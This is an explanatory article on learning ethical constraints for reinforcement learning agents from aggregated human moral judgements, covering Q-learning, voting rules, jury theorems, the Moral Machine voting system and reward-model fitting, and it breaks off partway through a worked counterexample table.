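# Learning ethical constraints for reinforcement learning agents from aggregated human moral judgements

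## The basic terms of agents, norms and votes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically. The designers of a delivery robot can reward it for completing a delivery, but they can rarely list in advance everything that other people would find wrong with how it got there. One remedy is to collect moral judgements from many people, combine them by a voting rule or a similar procedure, and train the agent to respect the result.

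The older remedy is to write the rules down. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, compare this with learning from people. Regulators can easily oversee explicit rules, but defining "harm" for a robot that may meet any situation remains very hard, and rules can contradict one another. Learning from people picks up preferences that nobody has formalised, and it can adapt when those preferences change. It also needs a lot of data, offers no guarantees, and lets the agent exploit flaws in the learned signal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue for learning because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it.

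### How an agent learns

Suppose a parcel-delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery and loses 1 for each step. The road takes 8 steps, so a delivery by road brings 10 − 8 = 2. A shortcut through somebody's garden takes 4 steps and brings 10 − 4 = 6, which is 4 more than the road.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, describe such a problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* by three signals that pass between the agent and its environment. The agent observes a state and chooses an action, and one time step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The formal name for this loop is a Markov decision process. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis about a delivery agent much like this one,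 writes it as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, P, R, μ, γ):

- S is the set of states. Here a state is the robot's position.
- A is the set of actions: a move left, right, up or down.
- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and on this simple map every move succeeds with probability 1.
- R is the reward function: −1 for each step, with 10 added on the step that completes the delivery.
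- μ is the distribution of starting states. The robot always starts at the depot, where the road and the shortcut part.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the garden example it is 1, so every reward counts in full.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, uses a shorter tuple, (S, A, P, R), and introduces the discount factor separately.

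"Markov" means that the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects those chances. This matters for moral questions. If crossing the garden is fine once the owner has agreed, the state must include that agreement, or the agent cannot tell whether it has permission to cross.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One run of the task, from depot to delivery, is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return. Learning means finding a policy with the highest expected return. One common method is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

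Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the robot makes the final step of a delivery, it receives 10 − 1 = 9, and the estimate for that step rises to 4.5. The next time it rises to 6.75. Over many episodes, with enough random moves early on for the robot to try both routes, the estimates for earlier steps, back to the depot, also come to reflect the delivery reward. The estimate for stepping into the garden settles at 6. The estimate for setting out along the road settles at 4, not 2, because the best course after one step along the road is to turn back and cross the garden (−1 − 1 + 6). The garden has the higher estimate, so the robot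 crosses it every time once the random moves stop.

### Why the task reward is not enough

The robot in the garden has not malfunctioned. It has found the best policy for the reward it was trained on, and no term in that reward stands for the owner or the flower beds. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved and to keep out of it any instruction on how to achieve it. That is sound advice for chess, where rewarding captured pieces could produce an agent that takes pieces and loses games. But people's objections to a delivery through the garden are all about the how. (The same chapter does suggest a negative reward for a can-collecting robot when somebody yells at it, which is a moral judgement of a crude kind, from one voter.)

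Dargasz gives a more serious example, in which an agent carries a package across a narrow bridge over dangerous water. The agent may knock people off the bridge, and others fall in by accident and drown unless it rescues them. If the state holds only the agent's position and the only reward is +1 for arrival, neither group affects what the agent learns. She then considers including the people in the state and adding moral terms to the same reward, with −1 for pushing somebody in and +1 when everyone has been rescued. A delivery that knocks one person into the water then totals 0 before discounting, the same as standing still. When moral and practical values share one scale, somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other. Alcaraz makes the point through Pinocchio, whom he interprets as an agent that will do anything for a reward and so needs an external conscience.

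### Norms and moral judgements

A norm is a rule that forbids, requires or permits an action under stated conditions. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, writes F for a prohibition, O for an obligation and P for a permission, with the condition after a bar. For example, F(cross | no consent) forbids crossing the garden when the owner has not consented. Each operator can be defined using the others. Forbidding an action means requiring the agent not to do it, and permitting an action means not requiring the agent to refrain from it. Norms also have exceptions. In Alcaraz's terms, a permission to cross when someone in the garden needs help would defeat the prohibition, so crossing would not violate it.

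He also distinguishes these regulative norms from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. A robot needs constitutive norms more than a person does, because its sensors register positions on a map and the norms must define which positions count as somebody's garden.

A moral judgement is one person's verdict, rating or comparison about the rightness of an action. It concerns a particular case, whereas a norm covers every case that meets its condition. People can state a judgement directly, as in the first three forms below, or reveal it through their conduct, as in the fourth.

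| Form | What the person provides | In the garden example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes or no | "Crossing is wrong" |
| Rating | A number on a scale | 2 out of 10 for crossing |
| Pairwise comparison | A choice between two options | The road is better than the garden |
| Demonstration | Their own behaviour | The person carries the parcel by road |

In Dargasz's design the verdicts come from a "moral judge", a person or a group of stakeholders, who can tell the agent after the event that it ignored a reason to rescue someone. In her experiments a rule-based program plays the judge. The ratings in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) are people's scores for the morality of single actions, adapted from written moral scenarios. The scores serve directly as the agent's reward. Pairwise comparisons are the usual material for training language models: an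 annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) relies on demonstrations, using data on human behaviour to adjust the reward. The people in the data need not have been doing the agent's task, which keeps the data cheap to collect, but the method assumes that they were behaving ethically.

Each form leaves out some information. A verdict doesn't show how strongly someone feels. A rating does, but one person's 2 may be another's 4. A comparison can show that someone prefers the road to the garden, but not whether they think both are acceptable or both are wrong. A demonstration is the most ambiguous of the four, because the person who took the road may only have wanted to keep their shoes clean. People can also supply general principles instead of judgements on cases. *Social Choice Should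 Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses this option alongside comparisons.

People will disagree whatever form their judgements take. Tennant and colleagues note that whether an action counts as correct depends on who is giving the feedback, when and in what context, so there is often no set of right answers to train on. Standard methods for language models treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues object that when people hold different values, fitting one reward to all of them is already a way of deciding between them. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this is a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's opinions into one collective decision.

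### Three voting rules and a cycle

In this setting, a voter is anyone whose moral judgement counts, and an aggregation rule is a procedure for combining the voters' judgements into one. Three such rules are basic.

Majority rule picks the option that more than half of the voters support. With two options and an odd number of voters, it always gives an answer, but with three or more options, there may be no option that more than half of the voters rank first.

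Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all n options. An option gets n − 1 points for each first place, n − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for each last place. The option with the most points in total wins.

The Copeland rule compares every pair of options by majority vote and selects the option with the best record of wins and losses.

The choice between them can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an example with 21 voters and four options:

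| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Option A has the most first places, 8, but not a majority, and 13 voters put it last. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. The Copeland rule elects C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option should win. Jean-Charles de Borda thought that the size of each victory should count too, and B finishes ahead of C in the Borda count because of its large margin over D. Theorists still disagree about who was right.

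Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner to argue over. Three voters and three options are enough:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. The Borda and Copeland rules also produce a tie, since each option has 3 Borda points and one win and one loss under Copeland. If an agent must choose one of the three options, two of the three voters will prefer the same alternative to whichever one it chooses.

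Both tables are examples of preference aggregation, in which voters rank alternatives. Judgement aggregation combines yes-or-no answers to logically linked questions. There are strong arguments for majority rule on a single yes-or-no question, but one well-known weakness is that a lukewarm majority can overrule a minority that cares a great deal.

### From judgements to a trained agent

The approach has four stages, and the garden shows what each involves.

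1. Collect judgements. Five people judge whether it is wrong for the robot to cross the garden.
2. Combine them. An aggregation rule turns the five answers into one; under majority rule, three matching answers settle it.
3. Turn the result into a training signal. The designer might subtract a penalty from the reward for crossing, set a limit on crossings that no task reward can buy off, or have the agent learn to put compliance ahead of the task.
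4. Train the agent. The robot learns a new policy under the changed signal.

Methods built on written rules can skip the first two stages, and some use a shield or a supervising module to block a forbidden action at the moment of choice. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), found that most of the learning methods it examined changed either the reward function or the policy. It also found that research teams seldom shared test settings and generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. Such comparisons show that an intervention has an effect but are little help in choosing between two interventions.

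In practice the stages are often merged. In AJAR, an earlier framework that Alcaraz co-developed, several judging programs each evaluate the agent's actions against one moral value. After every action, each judge weighs the arguments for and against it and produces a score. A function then combines the scores with the task reward into a single number, so the same operation aggregates the judgements and produces the training signal.

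Developers of language models commonly run the second stage without choosing a rule. They fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to the annotators' comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that under ideal conditions, where the data is complete and the model can score each response independently, the usual fitting method ranks responses by Borda score. Here, a response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking by this score favours responses that nearly everyone can accept over ones that divide people. Many developers first reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to the majority's choice, which changes the implicit rule to Copeland's.

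The same survey identifies two gaps between an election and a trained agent. First, voters in an election rank all the candidates, but annotators see only a small sample of the cases an agent will meet, so the agent has to extend their judgements to new situations and to people nobody asked. Second, a reward that combines people's judgements fairly can still produce a policy that doesn't combine them fairly, because strong optimisation turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. The garden robot is an extreme case because it takes the shortcut on every delivery for a gain of 4 and would do the same for a gain of 1.

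## Who the voters are and what their agreement shows

Suppose that four of the five people in the garden example judge it wrong for the robot to cross, and the designer trains the robot to keep to the road. Two different reasons could justify following the majority. On the epistemic reading, the four are probably right, because agreement between people is evidence about what is right, just as agreement between thermometers is evidence about the temperature. On the procedural reading, the vote has authority because people disagree and need a fair way to settle the matter, so it keeps that authority even if the four are mistaken.

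Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the two readings are hard to combine. The claim that crowds reach better answers requires a standard of "better". Using the crowd's own opinion as the standard would be circular, so the standard must come from a moral view that someone chose beforehand. But on the procedural reading, designers should not choose a moral view for everyone else.

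### Agreement as evidence

The main support for the epistemic reading is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and it has two premises about the voters:

- Competence: each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is greater than 0.5.
- Independence: given which option is correct, one voter's mistake makes another voter's mistake neither more nor less likely.

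If both premises hold, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

Take five voters who are each right with probability 0.6. Exactly three of them can be right in 10 ways, each with probability 0.6³ × 0.4², which comes to 0.346 in all. Exactly four are right with probability 0.259, and all five with probability 0.078. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time, against 60% for one voter alone. Larger groups magnify the effect, in whichever direction it runs:

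| Chance that each voter is right | Correct majority, 5 voters | Correct majority, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 2% |

Moral judgements often violate the theorem's premise that votes are independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors see one shared body of evidence, so their votes are more closely linked than the theorem allows. Suppose that 101 people judge garden crossings from videos. The video points to the right answer in 80% of cases and to the wrong one in the rest, and each viewer independently follows it with probability 0.6. The majority is then right about 79% of the time, and adding viewers cannot raise this above 80%. A shared upbringing or religion can limit accuracy in the same way.

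Treating each video as a separate case restores independence, since the viewers' remaining errors are unrelated to one another. But the competence premise then fails for every misleading video, because each viewer is more likely to be wrong about it than right. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension of this kind between the two premises. They attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

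Researchers can check how well people estimate distances by measuring the distances, but they have no answer key for moral questions such as whether the robot may cross the garden. If people are wrong slightly more often than they are right, adding voters makes the collective answer worse. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that the same theorem can be used to argue for leaving moral questions to experts, with only experts voting. Eleven independent experts who are each right with probability 0.8 produce a correct majority about 99% of the time, which is no worse than the crowd of 101 in the table. So the theorem can't be used to choose between a crowd and a panel until somebody has measured how competent each is.

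Jury theorems also assume that a correct answer exists, and Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Steingrüber and Baum note that it fits awkwardly with the usual motive for voting on moral questions, which is doubt about whether such questions have a single correct answer. Parts of a moral judgement clearly do have one, such as whether the robot's wheels will crush the seedlings, and the epistemic reading is most convincing on questions like this. Conitzer and colleagues claim that broad input makes feedback more accurate on questions of truth and fact, and add that a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

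Finally, the votes have to be sincere. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response from 0 to 10 and the designer takes the average. Two give it 6. The third thinks it deserves 3, which would make the average 5, but reports 0 instead. This lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. If the designer took the median, it would be 6 either way, so the third person would have no reason to exaggerate. Even honest raters can cause trouble if they apply a different moral theory from the one the designer had in mind.

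### The vote as a source of authority

The procedural reading doesn't need a correct answer. In Steingrüber and Baum's reconstruction of the argument for it, reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much weight each deserves, so a designer cannot justify an agent's norms by showing that they are true. Advocates of voting try to justify them politically instead, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say.

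In their view, coercion most needs justifying. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, it restricts what its user can do, and the people who set its norms are responsible. This favours voting over expert judgement only if four claims hold: an agent's norms can coerce people, the coercion is unjustified without a vote, a vote can justify it, and experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

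Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat in person, is not being coerced, so a market with several differently designed assistants could remove the problem without a vote. Experts can also use decision rules for moral uncertainty, such as one that scores each option under several moral theories, weights the scores by each theory's credibility, and picks the option with the highest total. Voting itself rests on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. When people disagree deeply, the norms they can all accept may be too minimal to regulate an agent.

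The option of switching helps users more than bystanders. The owner of the garden isn't a customer of the delivery company, so they can't choose a more considerate robot. The procedural case is therefore strongest for people affected by an agent they didn't choose.

Conitzer and colleagues make a more practical case for careful aggregation. They expect it to produce systems that are fairer, because more people's input counts, and more widely accepted. They warn that ad hoc methods could marginalise whole groups and create conflict between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them. The paper contains no experiment that tests these predictions.

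### Whose views, how to measure them, how to combine them

Seth Baum's main objection is that society has no single view for a designer to look up. The result depends on who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. Designers cannot leave these choices to the voting process, because somebody has to set up the process first. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage in the United States, where women first gained the vote when men voted to extend it to them.

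Standing determines whose views count. If a self-driving car learns its style only from the people who ride in it, they get the speed they want while everyone else has to live with the pollution. Baum cites a study in which the way a car was programmed changed its energy efficiency by 13% per mile. A vote of adults would leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Parents may speak for their children, but future generations have no such protection, and people tend to care less about events the further off they are. A robot that manages livestock and learns only from humans could continue to treat the animals badly. Future people and animals can't answer a questionnaire, so the designer has to decide who votes on their behalf. If AI systems ever merited standing, anyone able to copy them could swamp the vote.

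Even for one person, different ways of measuring moral views can give different answers. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, but one that asks her how people should drive will save energy. To show how much results can vary between methods, he cites a review of 41 studies of how strongly people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ran from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate the future counts for more than the present, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some theorists would rather measure what people would want after long reflection, but Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves moral views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children.

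The views can be combined using the voting rules of the previous section, along with some less obvious ones. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so the most persistent users had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have prevented that, but it leaves minorities exposed to the majority. Combining views is also difficult when some people hold values they refuse to trade off against anything else. If one person would never permit heavy pollution and another would never restrict how people drive, a rule that weighs strength of feeling has to compare two infinitely strong preferences that conflict.

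Baum thinks this strengthens the case for designers choosing a moral view and building it in, but he also finds that they would face many of the same choices. Designers of an agent that maximises welfare must decide whether to count the welfare of animals and future people, and that decision may affect the agent's behaviour more than the choice between voting and written rules does. His argument therefore undermines the idea that voting is neutral without showing that written rules are.

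In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "aggregation". Moral aggregation weighs the morally relevant features of an option. Social aggregation combines different people's judgements. Their example is a moderation program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the Vietnam War photograph "Napalm Girl". Removing it respects a norm about images of naked children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up violates that norm but preserves access to a historical document and to public-domain material.

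One consideration favours removing the post, and two favour leaving it up. If an option needs two considerations in its favour to be permissible, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

A company could ask a thousand people what to do instead of choosing between these tests. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this moves the moral choice elsewhere and often makes it harder to see. Each respondent weighs the considerations privately, and the company still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine the replies.

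They also question whether every voter should count equally on every issue. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a liberalism condition, under which some decisions belong to particular individuals whatever everybody else prefers. Under this condition, the garden's owner would decide whether the robot could cross it, even if all the neighbours were happy to let it cross. Sen proved that no rule can always guarantee such rights alongside certain other desirable properties, so a designer who wants to protect the rights may have to give up one of those properties.

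### Asking the same person twice

Both readings assume that each voter has a judgement to report. Surveys for training AI systems usually ask each question once, so they cannot show whether the same person would answer differently next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make them less recognisable. The researchers analysed 19 participants in one study and 52 in another. For each repeated pair, they measured stability as the percentage of times a participant chose whichever patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

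When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, stability was 99% or more. On the controversial pairs, where fewer than 75% of responses favoured one patient, it was 86–90%. The paper's abstract puts instability at 10–18%, but its tables show about 10–14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time. The paper also cites work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants switched sides.

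Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Answers were also less stable when a participant's other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority for them. This makes training a model harder, because close calls best show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two.

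Inconsistent answers can change the result of a close vote. In one pair, Patient A stood to gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while Patient B stood to gain 20 years and had none. Patient A received 52.9% of the responses, and average stability was 86.4%. If 28 of the 52 participants usually favoured A, 24 usually favoured B, and each independently departed from their usual choice 13.6% of the time, a single survey would give B an outright majority about one time in five.

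This inconsistency is a fairly mild problem for the epistemic reading. A person who changes their answer 14% of the time can be right at most 86% of the time, but their accuracy can still be well above 0.5, and independent errors cancel out in a larger group. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for the procedural reading, since it is unclear which answer the person would want to count. The evidence is also limited, because the samples were small and mostly American, nobody had a personal stake in the outcome, and every question was about kidneys.

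### Who answers and who loses

The people who answer a survey may differ from the people it is supposed to represent. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited evaluators through online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and through platforms built for the purpose. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used the choices of 1.3 million people from one such platform, the Moral Machine website about self-driving cars. The kidney study also narrowed its sample by admitting only workers with an approval rating of at least 98% and, in the larger study, excluding 30 of the 82 people recruited from the analysis because they answered fewer than half of the questions.

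A large sample doesn't correct the bias that arises when some people are more likely to reply than others. Suppose that 40% of residents object to robots in gardens, and that objectors are twice as likely as others to reply to a survey. Objectors will make up about 57% of the replies, so a minority view will look like the majority's however many people reply.

Minorities can also lose out when the sample represents the population perfectly. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed a method that describes each person's preferences by a list of weights, such as how much the number or age of the people at risk matters to them, and then averages the lists. Their simplified model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. They asked how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree.

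By their geometry, a minority of 30% that disagrees with the majority on half of all cases wins about 26% of the disputes. If it disagrees on five cases in six, it wins only about 13%. The minority's share falls just as its need for protection grows, because averaging two nearly opposite sets of weights gives a result that points mostly in the majority's direction.

Those figures assume honest reports. If the groups report strategically, the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel the minority's influence. The paper proves that the majority wins every dispute whenever the contest has a stable outcome in which each group settles on one report. Both examples above have such an outcome, so the 30% minority would win none of the disputes. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views, there is no stable outcome of this kind.

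Other rules have problems too. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, as it did with the ratings, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Letting one randomly chosen person decide rewards honesty and gives a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes on average, but it leaves a serious moral question to luck. These results come from a mathematical model that treats each group as uniform. Real groups never are, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem remains when opinions vary within each group.

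### Sampling, weighting and deliberation

One remedy is to choose the voters more carefully. Conitzer and colleagues recommend drawing a representative group from everyone the system affects, using methods developed for citizens' assemblies. The people affected could also elect representatives or delegate their vote to someone they trust, and dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Good sampling would correct the garden survey if the people invited took part. It would not help the 30% minority in Feffer and colleagues' model, which already has its proportional share of voters but still loses more than its share of disputes.

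Weighting can correct a skewed sample after the replies are in. Counting each objector's reply at half weight would bring the objectors in the survey back to 40%. But the designer would have to know that objectors were twice as likely to reply, and adjusting for age or region would not reveal this if they were more likely to reply in every age group and region. Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people whose answers depend on somebody else's. Either would break the rule of anonymity, under which swapping two voters' ballots does not change the result. They leave open whether that democratic norm should apply to AI development. For unstable answers, Boerstler and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of asking important questions more than once.

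Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values, and they want people to debate the issues as well as vote. They argue for this but don't test it. Seth Baum is less hopeful about debate, because groups are prone to groupthink and favouritism towards their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people working alone. In terms of the jury theorem, discussion can help by bringing out facts that some people had missed, which makes them more competent, but it also hurts by making their mistakes less independent.

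Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the work between the public and experts. Residents might list reasons for or against crossing a garden, such as privacy, damage to plants or an urgent delivery of medicine. An expert panel, which someone would still have to appoint, could add reasons the residents had overlooked or veto ones it considered unacceptable.

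## Learning voters' preferences and combining them by a voting rule

An agent can't consult voters every time it has to act. One solution is to learn a model of each voter from a small number of answers, then combine the models' predictions by a voting rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes such a system for self-driving cars, built from visitors' answers to dilemmas on the Moral Machine website. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which of two groups it should spare.

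### From 18 million choices to one vote

The researchers had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. They described every outcome x by 23 numbers. Twenty are counts of each type of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The other three record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total.

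The second step is to fit a model to each person's choices. The model has a list of 23 weights, β, one for each number. To score an outcome, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives β·x. People don't always answer consistently, so the model also adds some random variation to each score. The chance that the person prefers x to z is then

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

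where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. The best weights are the ones that make the person's actual choices most probable. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

Third, the researchers average the 1.3 million lists of weights into a single list. They do this in advance because a car with failed brakes has only a split second to choose, too little time to run a million models. The averaged weights define a summary model of the whole population. For any set of outcomes, this model implies what share of voters would rank them in each possible order. Finally, when a dilemma arises, the car applies a voting rule to those shares.

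### Swap-dominance

Carrying out the final step directly would still be slow. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the car would need the share of voters who hold each one. Somebody would also have to choose a voting rule. The researchers avoid both problems with a concept they call swap-dominance.

Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Here is an example with three options:

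| A above B | Share of voters | A and B exchanged | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | B, A, C | 20% |
| A, C, B | 15% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 15% | C, B, A | 10% |

Each share on the left is at least as large as the one beside it, so A swap-dominates B. It also swap-dominates C. The paper proves that an option which swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The Borda count and the Copeland rule both qualify. Roughly, the reason is that if such a rule elected B and not A, it would have to elect A and not B once everyone exchanged A and B on their ballots. But A has more support on the original ballots than on the exchanged ones, so it should have won on the original ballots too.

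In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the higher average score always swap-dominates the one with the lower. The car can therefore choose an outcome without running the vote. It computes one sum per outcome using the averaged weights and picks the outcome with the highest score.

This shortcut works because averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements. The 21 voters in the first section elected B under the Borda count and C under the Copeland rule, so none of their options can have swap-dominated all the others. A real population may be divided in the same way, but the summary model cannot represent that division or a Condorcet cycle. Averaging the weights is therefore the choice that matters. One side effect in this model is that people who answer consistently get larger weights than people with the same priorities who waver, so they influence the average more.

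### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers first tested the system on artificial voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, they compared the Borda winners under the true and learned weights. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and in 92.4% when each had made 100. A separate test of the averaging step, also with artificial voters, reached 93.9% as the number of voters grew.

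On the Moral Machine data, they could test only the averaging. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

Both sides of that comparison come from fitted models. The figures show that averaging loses little information about the models, but not that the car would choose as the 1.3 million people would. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what those people would collectively choose. The individual models must also be rough, since each fits 23 weights to about 14 answers. Some of the errors should cancel in the average, but nobody has measured how many.

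The system also decides only single dilemmas. The researchers intend it for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. The system has no sequence of states and no return to maximise, and the researchers didn't train a reinforcement learning agent with it. A car that slowed down earlier might never face the dilemma, but the visitors were never asked about its speed.

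### Pooling everyone's comparisons

A simpler method ignores who gave which answer and fits one set of scores to all the comparisons. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* mentions a parallel project that learned shared weights from 289 online workers and used the weights to break ties in kidney allocation, without an explicit vote. Developers of language models do much the same when they fit a reward model.

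They usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out in its standard form. Every option x has a reward r(x), and

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The curve is similar to the one in the Moral Machine models, but here everyone shares one set of rewards, so disagreement counts as noise.

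Suppose that the delivery robot has a third option, which is to wait until the garden's owner comes home. Five residents rank the options as follows:

| Residents | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | Garden, road, wait |
| 2 | Road, wait, garden |

The garden beats the road by 3 votes to 2 and beats waiting by the same margin. The road beats waiting by 5 to 0. The majority's ranking is therefore garden, road, wait. But if each resident compares every pair once and the designer pools the 15 answers, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for the road, 0 for the garden and −1.24 for waiting. The model ranks the road first and predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the garden, although only 40% do.

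This happens because the best fit matches each option's total wins, which are 7 for the road, 6 for the garden and 2 for waiting. These totals are also the Borda scores, consistent with Halpern and colleagues' result for complete data. The road's unanimous victory over waiting makes up for its narrow defeat by the garden.

Many people would be happy with that outcome, since nobody ranks the road last. But the outcome depends on which questions the designer happened to ask. If the residents had compared only the garden and the road, the same method would have put the garden first.

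### When pooling overrides a unanimous vote

Social choice theorists judge rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. Two of them matter here:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

Pooling breaks the second in the garden example. It can also break the first when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, as it was in the Moral Machine models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge, Halpern and colleagues, proves this, and Rawat restates the proof. The counterexample has six options, which could be delivery routes described by how much garden they cross and how quiet they are, both relative to route C. In Rawat's version, 60% of voters value garden shortcuts and quiet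 equally. The other 40% dislike crossing gardens and don't care about quiet.

| Route | Garden | Quiet | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

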